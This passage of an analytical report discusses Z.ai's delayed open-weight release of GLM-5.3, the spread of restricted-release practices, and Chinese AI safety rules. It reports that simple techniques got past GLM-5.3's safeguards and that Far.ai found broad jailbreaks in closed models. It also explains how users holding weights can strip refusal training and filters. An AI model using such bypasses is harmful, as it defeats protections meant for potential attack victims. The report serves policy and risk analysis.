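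Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai planned to spend about two weeks on security assessments and stronger safeguards. It had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A few partners received access first, and Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

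Z.ai's plan resembled Anthropic's, which had offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April. Measured from then, restricted release took about four months to reach a Chinese follower. UK AISI estimates that cyber capabilities spread in four to seven months, so the practice spread as fast as the capabilities. But the lag depends heavily on the starting date. It is seven and a half years if measured from 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse.

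The more important difference is how long each company restricted access. Anthropic continued to limit access to its Mythos models, while the parameters of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were on Hugging Face by 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). GLM-5.2 had the permissive MIT licence, but the GLM-5.3 licence requires some large companies that host the model for others to pass a security review by Z.ai, according to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026). This requirement could improve safety at legitimate hosting companies, but it will not stop an attacker who ignores the licence. The attacker would still need more than an ordinary home computer, because even a compressed version takes at least 217 GB of memory to run.

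It is hard to tell what the two weeks achieved. The model card released with the parameters lists the same three cyber scores for GLM-5.3 that Z.ai announced on 14 August, and no results for safeguards, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the released version is any safer than the one Z.ai held back. In the meantime, Z.ai had apparently published the parameters of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

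*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later tested both models and found that fairly simple techniques could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic also found that, on one test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks about as often as Mythos Preview. Anthropic is a competitor and has argued that open release is dangerous, so an independent test would be better evidence. If the result is right, a follower took about four months to match a capability that Anthropic had restricted, and then made it available to everyone.

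The delay probably helped defenders somewhat. Z.ai reported that its GLM models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and each flaw the projects fixed before the release was one fewer for attackers to use. But two weeks is a short time to fix flaws and get users to install the updates, and the delay does not help with flaws found later.

### Why a model can travel without its safeguards

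A company that downloads GLM-5.3 gets the model's full capability the same day, but not Z.ai's filters, its monitoring staff or the judgement of whoever decided to wait two weeks. The download does include the model's training to refuse some requests, because that training changes the parameters. But UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that users who have the parameters can often reverse that training.

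Suppose a model refuses 80% of malicious requests, and a separate filter in the developer's service catches 90% of the rest, so 2% succeed. If someone runs the model elsewhere without the filter, its capabilities are the same but 20% of malicious requests succeed. If that person also removes the refusals, the capabilities still don't change, and all of the malicious requests succeed.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answer. This precaution may therefore be less effective for a model that can search the web.

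Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The owner of a closed model can fix such a weakness for all users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope people switch to it.

Safety practices also cost money that a follower may not have. Anthropic plans to spend at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation with Accenture, while Z.ai's entire revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. A smaller company could test its models for far less, but it would still have to take engineers away from work that customers notice.

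Few customers would reward that choice. Governments could create an incentive for it, but the White House's framework for reviewing cyber risk is voluntary and applies to certain closed models, according to The Next Web. It reportedly did not yet cover open ones.

### What outsiders can do with an open model

Open release partly makes up for this by letting other people test the model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, assessed it within about three weeks of its release, and published results that Z.ai had not provided. It did this without the written approval that OpenAI's assessors need. Outsiders may therefore know more about the faults of an open-weight model whose developer publishes no safety tests than about those of a closed model whose developer tests extensively. But they usually learn of these faults after release, when it is too late to withdraw the model.

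Outsiders can also use open models for defence. Besides the Hugging Face case, The Next Web mentions Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that screens text and images for content that breaks given rules, and Antares, a set of Cisco models that look for flaws in code. A follower with little money could add a filter like Shieldstral to its service without developing one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer to adapt.

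Some open-weight developers do test before release. The makers of Apertus, a Swiss research model, had the security company Orange Cyberdefense and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus assess its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). They also compared how much it helps with weapons of mass destruction to what a quick web search provides, and included versions with the refusals removed. Testing those versions is particularly suitable for open models because it measures what a malicious user could get after downloading one.

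The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the developer's own risk framework to another open-weight model. It rates the risk from chemical weapons as "Limited", partly because Beam's knowledge of chemistry is similar to that of other open-weight models. Researchers call the danger a model adds to what people can already do its marginal risk. This comparison is sensible for a single release, but it can miss risk that builds up over many, because the baseline rises with each release and a fixed threshold would not. If each new model is 5% more helpful to an attacker than the best one already available, no developer adds much risk, yet after 15 releases the help has doubled.

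### Chinese rules and commitments

The Future of Life Institute's indicators may miss practices in China. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, models should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they are not supposed to answer. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, also promised through an industry alliance to test their models for risks. These measures don't add any frameworks to the table, but the security assessment is compulsory, while American developers adopted most of their early practices voluntarily.

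However, the rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse of cyber or biological capabilities, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, quoted in The Next Web. A model could pass the Chinese assessment and still help build a working browser attack, as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's tests.

Chinese researchers outside the companies do study dangerous capabilities. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab tested leading models, including some from DeepSeek and Alibaba, in seven areas of risk. It used a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risks. So dangerous-capability tests of these companies' models existed by July 2025, even if the companies had published none themselves. The tests gave Shanghai AI Lab no say over whether DeepSeek or Alibaba released a model.

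That could change if the government adopted such tests. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, July 2026) reported that policy analysts thought tighter regulation of open-weight models might be close. Companies that already submit to an assessment before launch would need new test questions and people qualified to judge the answers, but not a new process. A new rule could reach DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai on the same day, which has not happened through voluntary adoption in three years.
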